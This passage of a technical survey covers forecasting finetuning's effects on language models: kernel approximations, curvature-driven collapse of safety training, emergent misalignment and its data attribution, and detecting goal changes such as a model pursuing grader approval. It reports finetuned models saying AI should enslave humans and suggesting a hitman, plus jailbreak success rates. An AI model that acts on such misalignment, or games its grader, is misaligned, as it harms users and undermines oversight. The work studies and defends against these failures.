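The effect is strongest at a middle rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappears with full finetuning. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. At rank 2, the student mentioned wolves less often than before finetuning, although the first-order formula would suggest an increase.

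The effect also depends on particular words in the prompt. Switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. When the student saw the ChatGPT prompt in both finetuning and testing, it answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time.

The derivation does not depend on LoRA, so it applies to full finetuning too. The effect did not appear there, which suggests that the first step's influence on the trait was either tiny or did not last. Nief and colleagues point out that a student could also match the numbers by learning their distribution directly, without the trait. They do not know why the student learns the trait in some runs and only the distribution in others.

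Another finding they cite fits the derivation better. The effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues removed from the training loss the few tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed. In the formula, tokens on which the two models agree add nothing to |J·g|².

### Does finetuning keep the same kernel?

A first-order forecast stays accurate for a whole finetuning run if the model's outputs change in proportion to the changes in its weights and its gradients stay about the same as before finetuning. Malladi and colleagues call this kernel behaviour. The kernel is then constant, so kernel regression gives the finetuned model's outputs without any finetuning.

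In 2022, Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base with 14 classification tasks. They phrased each task as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was" to a film review and comparing the scores for "great" and "terrible". The table gives accuracies for some of the tasks, with 64 training examples per class:

| Task | Finetuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
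| Subj (subjective or objective) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| MNLI (sentence inference) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Kernel regression came close to finetuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of these consistently met both conditions. Malladi and colleagues proved that very wide models should behave this way if they can almost do the task already, because small changes to the weights are then enough. The failures, such as TREC, fit this account. TREC's prompt was only a colon, which barely indicates the task. On tasks where the two methods had differed by about 3 percentage points, leaving out the prompt widened the gap to as much as 16.

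The thresholds were lenient, however. A task counted as linear if the first-order model achieved half of finetuning's improvement. A developer who wants to foresee side effects would need a much closer match.

Later tests used more data and larger models. In *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), the accuracies of kernel regression and finetuning had a correlation of 0.97 as the number of training examples grew from 1 to 1,000. Some correlation is expected, because any two methods that improve with more data will have correlated accuracies. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured the error of the first-order approximation directly in four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On SST-2, the error was 0.0076 and 0.018 for the two smaller models and less than 0.001 for the two larger ones. The models differ in more than size, so size may not explain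 the lower error.

A developer could also try to keep finetuning close to its first-order approximation. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

½·λ·‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the weights before finetuning. Without the penalty, their upper limit on how far the weights can move keeps growing with training time. With it, the limit levels off. The table gives results for RoBERTa-base, finetuned on SST-2 with LoRA. The third column is the KL divergence between the finetuned model's predictions and those of its first-order version:

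| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap from first-order version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 reduced the movement of the weights by 87% but reduced the gap by only 20%. The strongest penalty reduced the gap by 41%, but it also lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. Staying close to the starting weights therefore helps, but it does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

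### Changes in the kernel's size and shape

Two recent measurements of the kernel seem to conflict. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel keeps almost the same direction during finetuning, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the initial and later kernels. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that finetuning on example answers substantially changed the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers, barely changed it.

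Both can be right, because cosine similarity ignores changes in size. When the network w₁·w₂·x learns to output 2 instead of 1 at x = 1, every entry of its kernel doubles, a 100% change, but the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is exactly 1. A forecast with the old kernel predicts the right direction of change but underestimates its speed. When η·t reaches 0.5, it predicts an output of 1.63, while the true output is 1.76.

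*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a similar but weaker assumption from Ren and Sutherland, who found that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable while a language model is finetuned. If so, a kernel from the start of training could still rank inputs by how much a dataset will affect them.

High cosine similarity can also hide changes that matter for side effects. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and during finetuning the second rises to 10 while the eigenvectors stay the same. The cosine similarity between the kernels before and after finetuning is still 0.996, but the model now learns the second pattern ten times as fast. If that pattern were a rare behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, predictions from the original kernel would badly underestimate how quickly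 training could change it.

The contrast between the two kinds of training suggests that first-order forecasts should work better for reinforcement learning. But a forecast would also have to predict the data that the model generates and then trains on.

### Curvature and the loss of safety training

Finetuning can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests even when the dataset is harmless. One might hope to rule this out by checking that the finetuning gradient does not point in any direction that affects safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this check can fail because the gradient changes direction during training. (This is a different Springer from the one who studied overtrained OLMo models.)

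They use the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how sharply a model's output probabilities change as its weights move in each direction. Computed on safe answers to harmful requests, F identifies the directions in which a small movement does the most damage to safety. For a small total movement Δθ, the damage is approximately

½·Δθᵀ·F·Δθ

If g is the finetuning gradient at the start and H is the Hessian of the finetuning loss, the movement after a short training time t is approximately

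Δθ ≈ −t·g + ½·t²·H·g

The first term is the first-order forecast, and the second describes how curvature bends the path. If g has no component in the sensitive directions but H·g does, movement in those directions grows with t². Damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with t⁴.

For example, suppose a model has a weight u for a new skill and a weight s that affects safety, and that the finetuning loss is −u − u·s. At u = s = 0, the gradient is (−1, 0), so a first-order forecast is that s stays at 0. But as u grows, increasing s also lowers the loss, so training increases s too. After a time t, u is about t and s is about ½·t². If the damage is ½·s², it is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large.

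Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training, under three conditions:

1. Safety depends mainly on a few directions with high curvature.
2. The finetuning gradient initially has almost no component in those directions.
3. Curvature bends the path into them with at least a certain strength.

The resulting loss of safety is inevitable only where these conditions hold, although the researchers describe it as simply inevitable. They confirmed the first condition in their experiments. They did not test the t⁴ law itself, because measuring the third condition in a language model would have taken too much computation.

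The theorem also describes training without any safeguards, and it shows that checking only the first gradient is not enough. Removing the sensitive component from every step would still work in the example, because s would never move. Springer and colleagues argue that this defence fails in real models unless developers keep updating the list of sensitive directions, which rotate during training.

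In their experiments, they finetuned two small models on seven datasets and had another language model score the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the scores for five of the datasets:

| Finetuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (summaries of chats) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
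| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Training on the mathematics problems did almost as much damage to Qwen as training on bad medical advice, but barely affected Llama, so the content of a dataset is not enough to predict the damage. Springer and colleagues write that all finetuning made the models more harmful, but LoRA training on the chats or the mathematics did not raise Llama's scores.

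They also calculated an overlap score, Δθᵀ·F·Δθ, from approximations of both quantities. With full finetuning, it separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that another method had selected as likely to damage safety. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before any failure appears. Computing it requires finishing the finetuning, because Δθ is the difference between the finetuned and original weights. A developer can therefore use the score to assess a model before release, but not to forecast the finetuning run from the starting weights.

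*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also attributes the loss of safety to changing curvature, but describes a different starting point: safety training makes the relevant curvature flatter than in the baseline model, and harmless finetuning then concentrates it again in the late feedforward layers. The model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but this representation no longer reliably leads to a refusal. The paper finds that a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with safety are enough to cause the damage, as is commonly thought, but that it also occurs without them. A developer could therefore inspect every example's gradient at the starting weights, find no conflict, and still end up with an unsafe model.

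### Forecasting which neurons will matter

Some finetuning methods first find the parts of a network that matter for a task and then train mainly those. The parts that matter before finetuning may not be the ones that matter afterwards, especially if the model cannot yet do the task. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a very short training run to try to predict how much each part will matter after finetuning.

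Here, a part's importance is how much the output changes when the part's activation is replaced with its activation on an altered input. Attribution patching, an existing method, estimates this change to first order by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. In the network w₁·w₂·x, with an ordinary input of 1 and an altered input of 0, the hidden activations differ by w₁ and the derivative is w₂, so the hidden unit's importance is w₁·w₂.

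The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Finetune a copy of the model for one pass through 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. The resulting small change in the weights is Δθ.
2. Calculate how quickly each part's importance changes as the weights move, both at the starting weights and at weights K times as far along Δθ.
3. Average the two rates, multiply by the extended movement K·Δθ, and add the result to the current importance.
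4. Repeat this for ten values of K and average the forecasts.

In effect, the method estimates how important each part would be if the weights kept moving in the direction of the short run. Suppose the short run raises both weights of w₁·w₂·x from 1 to 1.001. With K = 400, the forecast importance is 1.96, close to the true value of 2 once the network has learned to output 2. With K = 100, it is 1.21. An accurate forecast therefore depends on knowing how far finetuning will move the weights.

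Chen and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B. In one version, they ranked individual entries of the weight matrices, which they call neurons, and trained only the top 20%. In the other, they ranked whole matrices and gave the important ones LoRA adapters of higher rank. The table gives accuracy after finetuning:

| Basis for the ranking | Logic, entries | Arithmetic, entries | Logic, matrices | Arithmetic, matrices |
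|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Untuned model | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Model after the short run | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Forecast | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

For logic, choosing entries by their importance in the untuned model was no better than choosing at random. The forecast did much better, and its advantage over the model from the short run grew as the arithmetic became harder. The comparison with full finetuning, which uses no ranking, is less informative. Full finetuning scored 15.7% on arithmetic questions with seven options, which is close to guessing and suggests that the training settings did not suit it.

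A forecast can improve accuracy without finding the right parts, so Chen and colleagues compared its top 50 parts with the top 50 in a fully finetuned model on four simple language tasks. The forecast got between 28% and 36% of them right, compared with 18% to 26% for the untuned model's ranking. About two thirds of the predicted parts were therefore still wrong. These figures may understate the method's value, because ten parts accounted for nearly 90% of the total estimated importance.

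Even for the highest-ranked parts, current importance was less than a tenth of the predicted change. The predicted ranking therefore depended almost entirely on how the model would respond to training rather than on what it currently computed.

The derivation assumes that every later step of finetuning goes in the same direction as the short run. This can fail, as in the example with u and s. After a run of t = 0.001, u is 0.001 and s is 0.0000005. Multiplying these values by K = 200 gives the correct value of 0.2 for u, but it gives 0.0001 for s, whose true value is about 0.02. The method would therefore underestimate the change in safety 200-fold. A longer initial run might capture more of the change in direction, but using 10% of the data instead of 1% made the forecasts worse on the task where Chen and colleagues tried it. With only one or two examples, the direction was too noisy.

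Choosing K is also hard. Chen and colleagues found good ranges by comparing forecasts with the fully finetuned model, which a developer making a real forecast would not have. Values from 10 to 80 worked for tasks on which the model's accuracy was initially near zero, and values below 10 worked for tasks it could already partly do. A developer could use this pattern to choose K for a new task, though it comes from only a handful of tasks with one-token answers.

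We also can't tell from a list of important weights how the model will use them. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on test questions before finetuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers to those questions were afterwards.

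## Predicting which traits finetuning will produce

A forecast of finetuning must specify what it predicts, such as a benchmark score, a trait like sycophancy, or the prompts on which the model's answers will change. Scores are the easiest to check, but developers worried about side effects care more about traits and prompts. Much recent work on forecasting traits uses emergent misalignment as its test, because the training data cover one narrow subject and the harmful behavior appears on others.

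### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or explanation. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user fed up with their husband. Finetuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

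Models trained on the same flawed code did not become similarly misaligned when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. Asking test questions that required answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected, so a forecast has to specify the prompts as well as the trait.

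Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually avoided it and kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because their Qwen models kept improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun to rise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to response length.

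A single misalignment rate may also be a poor target for prediction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 finetuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed.

### From influence to projection difference

Influence functions normally trace a particular answer back to the training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a trait instead. They represent it with a direction v in one layer's activations, such as a persona vector, which is a direction that seems to control a character trait like evil. The behaviour in the influence formula becomes v·a(x_test), the activation along v on a test input. The influence of a training example z is then

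I(z) = −∇(v·a(x_test))·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues simplify this formula until it needs no gradients at all. Let J_test and J_train be the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights, on the test input and the training example. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, the first gradient in the formula is J_testᵀ·v. The second is J_trainᵀ·g, for the weights up to that layer. (Later weights affect the loss but not v·a, so they drop out in the next step.) Replacing H with the identity matrix gives

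−v·M·g, where M = J_test·J_trainᵀ

M is a tangent kernel for activations instead of outputs. Its entries describe how the activations on the test input would move after a small training step that pushes on the training example's activations. The table lists all the steps. In the last two rows, x is the training prompt, y is its training answer, and y′ is the answer the model would give by itself.

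| Step | Resulting score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the chain rule | −v·J_test·H⁻¹·J_trainᵀ·g | Exact for weights up to the layer |
| Replace H with the identity | −v·M·g | Heuristic: ignores curvature |
| Replace M with the identity | −v·g | Heuristic: ignores how training carries over between inputs |
| Replace −g with a difference in activations | v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | Heuristic: the two only tend to go together |
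| Drop the model's own answer | v·a(x, y) | Heuristic: ignores what the model already does |

The fourth score is the projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors introduced without this derivation. The fifth is the vector filter. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign after the first formula, but the fourth step needs it because the gradient g points towards activations that raise the loss, and moving towards the training answer should lower it.

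Replacing M with the identity removes the test input from the formula. For a single layer a = W·x where only W trains, M is the identity multiplied by x_test·x_train. Suppose the test input is (1, 1), and the training inputs (2, 0) and (1, −1) push equally along v, with −v·g = 1 for each. Their influences are 2 and 0, but the simplified score is 1 for both.

In emergent misalignment, a developer most wants the information in M. Training on a bad medical answer clearly pushes the model towards harmful answers to medical questions, but the developer needs to know whether the push carries over to questions about boredom or marriage. The projection difference assumes that it carries over equally from every training example, which leaves only a comparison of the current model's activations on two texts. The method therefore uses a description of what the model computes as a substitute for a description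 of how training would change it, and only experiments can show when the substitute is good enough.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with four datasets: biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They finetuned a model on each dataset with LoRA, ranked the examples by each method, and retrained after removing either the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples. A language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the answers were, from 0 to 100.

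Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the traits in Qwen, and training only on those examples increased them. Training on the full mixture with insecure code gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a subset selected by influence gave a score about ten times as high. A small part of a dataset can therefore have a strong effect that the rest dilutes.

For the evil trait in Qwen, concept influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection difference and the vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice, which are relatively close to the test questions. They were less reliable on the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. One would expect ignoring M to cause trouble here, although the experiment did not isolate that step.

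For sycophancy, by contrast, the projection difference was the best method for Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, subtracting its own answer helped identify examples that would make it more so. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that used a trait direction, and insecure code caused no misalignment.

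The methods also differ greatly in cost. The table gives the time needed to score 1,000 examples, not counting the inverse Hessian, which the first two methods also require:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

Most of the extra time for the projection difference goes on generating the model's own answers.

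The vector filter, which needs the least compute, also did best on a real dataset. Kowal and colleagues finetuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. This raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8.

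These experiments are a limited test of forecasting. The two gradient-based methods used the finetuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly, which a forecaster would not yet have. The projection difference and the vector filter need only the original model. But the experiments tested how well the methods rank examples within a dataset, and a developer also needs to know whether the whole dataset will produce the trait.

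Training on text that strongly activates a trait direction does not necessarily produce the trait. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features that misalignment finetuning strengthens in four open models. Turning individual features up increased misalignment, and turning them down reduced it. Attribution traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Finetuning on these pages did not make the models misaligned, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A score based only on how strongly a text activates the features could easily fail to distinguish the web pages from the questions and answers.

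### Gradients that connect code to harm

Gradients can reveal a connection between insecure code and harmful answers that don't obviously resemble it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) collected harmful answers from two models that insecure code had already made misaligned, then compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example had a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in Qwen and 86.5% of the time in Mistral (chance is 50%). The secure examples closely matched the insecure ones, so the difference is unlikely to come from the topic. But the study tested only models in which the connection had already formed.

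A second experiment is closer to a forecast. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a popular finetuning dataset, with those of unsafe answers from another collection. They removed the 20% most similar to the unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker appended a specially optimised string:

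| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Rosser and Lee found that a language model reading each document was the best filter for risky financial advice. That filter hardly helped with Tulu 3, probably because very little in it looks harmful. The gradient filter removed many examples of failed program runs and arithmetic word problems, but Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the loss of safety.

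The gradients came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and covered only its last four blocks, with no correction for curvature. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 chips. These rough gradients were enough to improve the data for larger models from other families. The experiment measured resistance to attack but did not test whether the same scores predict a particular trait such as sycophancy.

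### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad medical advice often becomes misaligned more generally, though it could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues try to explain why in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to Reddy and colleagues, the paper argues that general misalignment is a more stable solution with a lower loss, and that it has more influence on how a model predicts its original training text.

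A model with two weights, g and m, shows how training can produce a general solution when it is easier to reach than a narrow one. The model's tendency to give a harmful answer is 3g + m on medical questions and 3g on all others. Both weights start at 0, and the model trains only on medical questions, with a target of 1. Each gradient step changes g three times as much as m, so training ends with g = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The tendency is then 1 on medical questions and 0.9 on all others. Setting m to 1 and leaving g at 0 would fit the training data equally well, but would require a change in the weights about three times as large.

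If the factor were 1/3 instead of 3, the tendency on non-medical questions would end at 0.1. The two versions give the same outputs before training and train on the same data, but their kernels differ. The kernel entry linking a medical question to a non-medical one is 9 in the first version and 1/9 in the second, while the entry linking two medical questions is 10 in the first and 10/9 in the second. The ratio of the two entries correctly predicts the final tendency on non-medical questions, which is 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

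Training can favour the narrow solution if it also discourages changes on other questions. In the example, this would hold g near zero and leave m to fit the medical data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites such a result for language models, in which a KL divergence penalty let finetuning produce narrow misalignment without general misalignment.

Varying the learning rate alone does not seem to keep a model better aligned outside its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They wanted a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On their larger sets of test questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with equal or higher training loss. This fits the idea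 that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but the evidence comes from only one model and one dataset.

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread to superposition, in which feature directions overlap, so strengthening one feature can partly activate another. For example, if the features for flawed advice and harmful intent have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 1 unit along the first also adds 0.3 along the second. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Minegishi and colleagues compared training data with a harmful direction and found that a shared geometry pushes the model's answers towards harm.

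The two explanations require different information for forecasting. Overlap between features exists before finetuning, so a description of the original model's activations could reveal it. How easily a model learns a solution depends on how much changing each weight changes the outputs, which activations alone do not determine. Both explanations could be true, and a large overlap could be one reason the general solution is easier to learn.

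### Which prompts will change

Even a badly misaligned model answers many questions normally. To predict which answers finetuning would change, Zhang and colleagues studied three combinations of model, training data and questions. They recorded the model's activation on each test question before finetuning, measured its squared size along each of 150 random directions, and fitted a sparse linear model to predict how harmless the answers would be after finetuning.

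These measurements explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in scores on questions left out of the fit. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24.1 for always guessing the average. Activations from the base model, before it had learned to follow instructions, did about as well as those from the instruction-trained model. Some of what makes a question vulnerable therefore seems to be present before any safety training.

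Fitting the predictor requires scores from the finetuned model, so it cannot forecast the results before training. It could still reduce testing, because a developer could test the finetuned model on some questions and predict its scores on the rest. Zhang and colleagues also found that the original model's activations could not fully explain the changes, because different datasets changed the answers to different questions.

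In another measurement, they compared test questions with the training data before finetuning. They found the 128 main directions of variation in the activations on training prompts, and calculated how much of each test question's activation lay along them. Activations with more overlap tended to shift more like those of the training prompts during finetuning. Halfway through the model, at the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for random directions. In the final layer, it explained only 26%.

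There is reason to expect such a relationship because the tangent kernel's entries depend partly on how similar the two inputs' activations are. But they also depend on the later layers, which this measurement does not include. A shift in a similar direction also may not be harmful, so high overlap alone would not identify the questions with dangerous answers.

### Splitting a gradient into labelled features

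The projection difference requires a direction chosen in advance, but a developer may not know which trait to look for. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of labelled directions at once, and Goodfire proposes combining these labels with the training gradient. Its example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic and also teach it to talk like a pirate all the time.

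For each SAE feature, Goodfire computes

(average over tokens of) z·(d·g)

Here z is how active the feature is, d is its direction, and g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The product d·g is the third score in Kowal and colleagues' derivation with its sign reversed. Multiplying it by z estimates how much the feature currently contributes to the loss. If z = 2 and d·g = −0.3 at some token, removing the feature there would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the feature helps predict the text and training would tend to strengthen it.

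In Goodfire's example, the features with notable scores included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". Such a list could draw attention to an unexpected side effect. But the formula gives an inactive feature a score of zero, no matter how strongly the gradient points along it, so it could miss a trait that is inactive while the model reads the training text. The formula also omits M, so it measures what the gradient does on that text but does not measure how far what the model learns will generalize.

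Goodfire wants to use such lists to control training, which it calls intentional design. A user might ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training algorithm would then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. A language model given written principles could make similar choices for every example. Goodfire says that removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the same behaviour another way. It reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, and names patterning as one of its inspirations.

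Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and wants better ways to interpret gradients, including parameter decomposition. The meaning of a feature may also change during training. Springer and colleagues showed that curvature can turn later gradients towards directions that the first gradient avoids, so a developer would need to repeat the analysis throughout the run. The pirate example shows the kind of list the method produces, but testing its forecasts would require comparing such lists with what models later learn.

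### Forecasts without an account of mechanisms

Statistical methods can forecast benchmark scores accurately without any account of features or circuits. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes each planned finetuning run with 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size and the share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 steps and include how quickly the loss falls and how consistent the gradients are. A collection of decision trees, trained on past runs, then uses these numbers to predict the final score.

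The researchers carried out over 1,300 finetuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept 370 for testing. The table compares predictions of accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Predictor | Typical error (percentage points) | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the early loss curve | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
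| ProxyLM, which uses smaller models' scores | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead, with all 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The trial run took under eight minutes on average, and doubling its length barely improved the forecasts. The error was larger for the other two models tested, at 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B. Each had its own predictor, but those predictors were trained on far fewer past runs.

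TuneAhead measures the network's response to training, but only through general properties such as the stability of the loss. These can indicate whether a run will go well, but not what else the model will learn. Secure and insecure code are similar in length, format and subject, so such properties would probably do little to distinguish them. Luo, Long and colleagues warn that TuneAhead does not assess safety.

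For traits, the closest equivalent is a forecaster from Chen and colleagues. They also built a benchmark of alignment forecasts, on which language models did poorly when prompted directly. In their forecaster, a language model investigates the dataset with search tools, and a second step rates how coherently the data push towards each failing. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers: the rating for the failing in question, the highest rating for any failing, how often the failing appeared in earlier finetuning runs, and how often the model already showed it.

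Given two randomly chosen cases, one in which a failing increased and one in which it did not, this forecaster gave the first a higher probability 80.1% of the time. The best directly prompted language model did so 65.3% of the time. The test used new datasets and models stronger than those in the training data. The highest rating for any failing was especially useful, with a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failings that appeared. How often the model already showed a failing was a poor predictor by itself, ranking the two cases correctly 41.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

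The forecaster uses neither activations nor gradients, so methods that use a model's internals should have to outperform it. A 2026 method by Mengru Wang and colleagues averages the original model's activations on the candidate data and adds the average to the model's activations on test questions. Chen and colleagues could not compare the forecaster directly with this method because it requires access to a model's internals, and many of the models in the test are proprietary.

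One weakness of the forecaster is that its training and test data define a failing by answers to multiple-choice questions. Filtering data with its forecasts had no clear benefit when the researchers tested models in open-ended conversations. The benchmark also favours methods that read the data, because differences between its datasets mattered more than differences between models, but reading the data would not reveal the risk of subliminal learning.

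## Detecting a change of goal during training

Forecasts of how training will change a model can be wrong, so developers also need to detect the changes that occur, preferably during the run. A change of goal is especially hard to detect because the model's answers on the training data may stay the same.

### What counts as a change of goal

Here, a model has a goal if its behaviour in many different situations tends towards the same result, whether or not it has anything like conscious wishes. Its goal changes when its behaviour across those situations starts to tend towards a different result.

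Suppose a model writes programs and a grader runs tests on them. Training could change the model's skill by making it a better programmer, its style by making it add more comments, or its knowledge by teaching it which cases the tests leave out. Its goal has changed if the model used to write programs that solve the user's problem and now writes whatever will pass the tests. A change of knowledge is the easiest to mistake for a change of goal, but a model that knows the gaps in the tests may still write programs that solve the user's problem.

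Traits such as flattery are harder to classify because they appear across many situations, yet a model can flatter everyone without steering towards any particular result. Emergent misalignment could be a change of trait or of goal, whereas the change in the tangent kernel at grokking reflects a new skill.

### Two models with the same reward

Imagine two models that behave alike on all the training data. Model A wants to get the task done, and model B wants the grader's approval. The grader makes no mistakes on the training data, so both models earn the same reward. They would behave differently only if a bad answer could fool the grader. (The bracket task has the same structure, with two algorithms in place of two goals.)

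A network with two weights is enough to show what each kind of description would reveal. Let T be 1 if an answer does the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let G be 1 if the grader would approve of the answer and 0 otherwise. The model scores each possible answer with

f = a·T + b·G

and gives the answer with the highest score. Model A has a = 1 and b = 0, while model B has a = 0 and b = 1.

| Answer | T and G | Score in A | Score in B | Gradient of the score, in both models | In the training data? |
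|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | yes |
| Bad | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | yes |
| Bad, but fools the grader | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | no |

The gradient of the score is (T, G) whatever the weights are, so the two models have the same tangent kernel. They also make the same errors on the training data, so training on that data would change both in the same way, and we couldn't distinguish them even with a complete record of the training gradients. In deeper networks, two models that earn the same reward might have different gradients, but this isn't guaranteed.

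Activations do better here because they differ between the models even on the training data. For a good answer, the two hidden activations, a·T and b·G, are 1 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 1 in model B. But T and G always agree on the training data, so a researcher would need an answer that fools the grader to tell which activation tracks the task and which tracks the grader's approval. On an ordinary bad answer, all the activations are 0 in both models. A researcher can therefore use activations to detect a goal only on inputs that engage it, and can tell which goal it is only on inputs where the two goals conflict.

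Training may also produce a mixture of the two goals. If both weights start at 0 and the target for good answers is 1, plain gradient descent raises them equally until each is 0.5. The resulting model gives a score of 0.5 to an answer that fools the grader.

### Comparing activations before and after training

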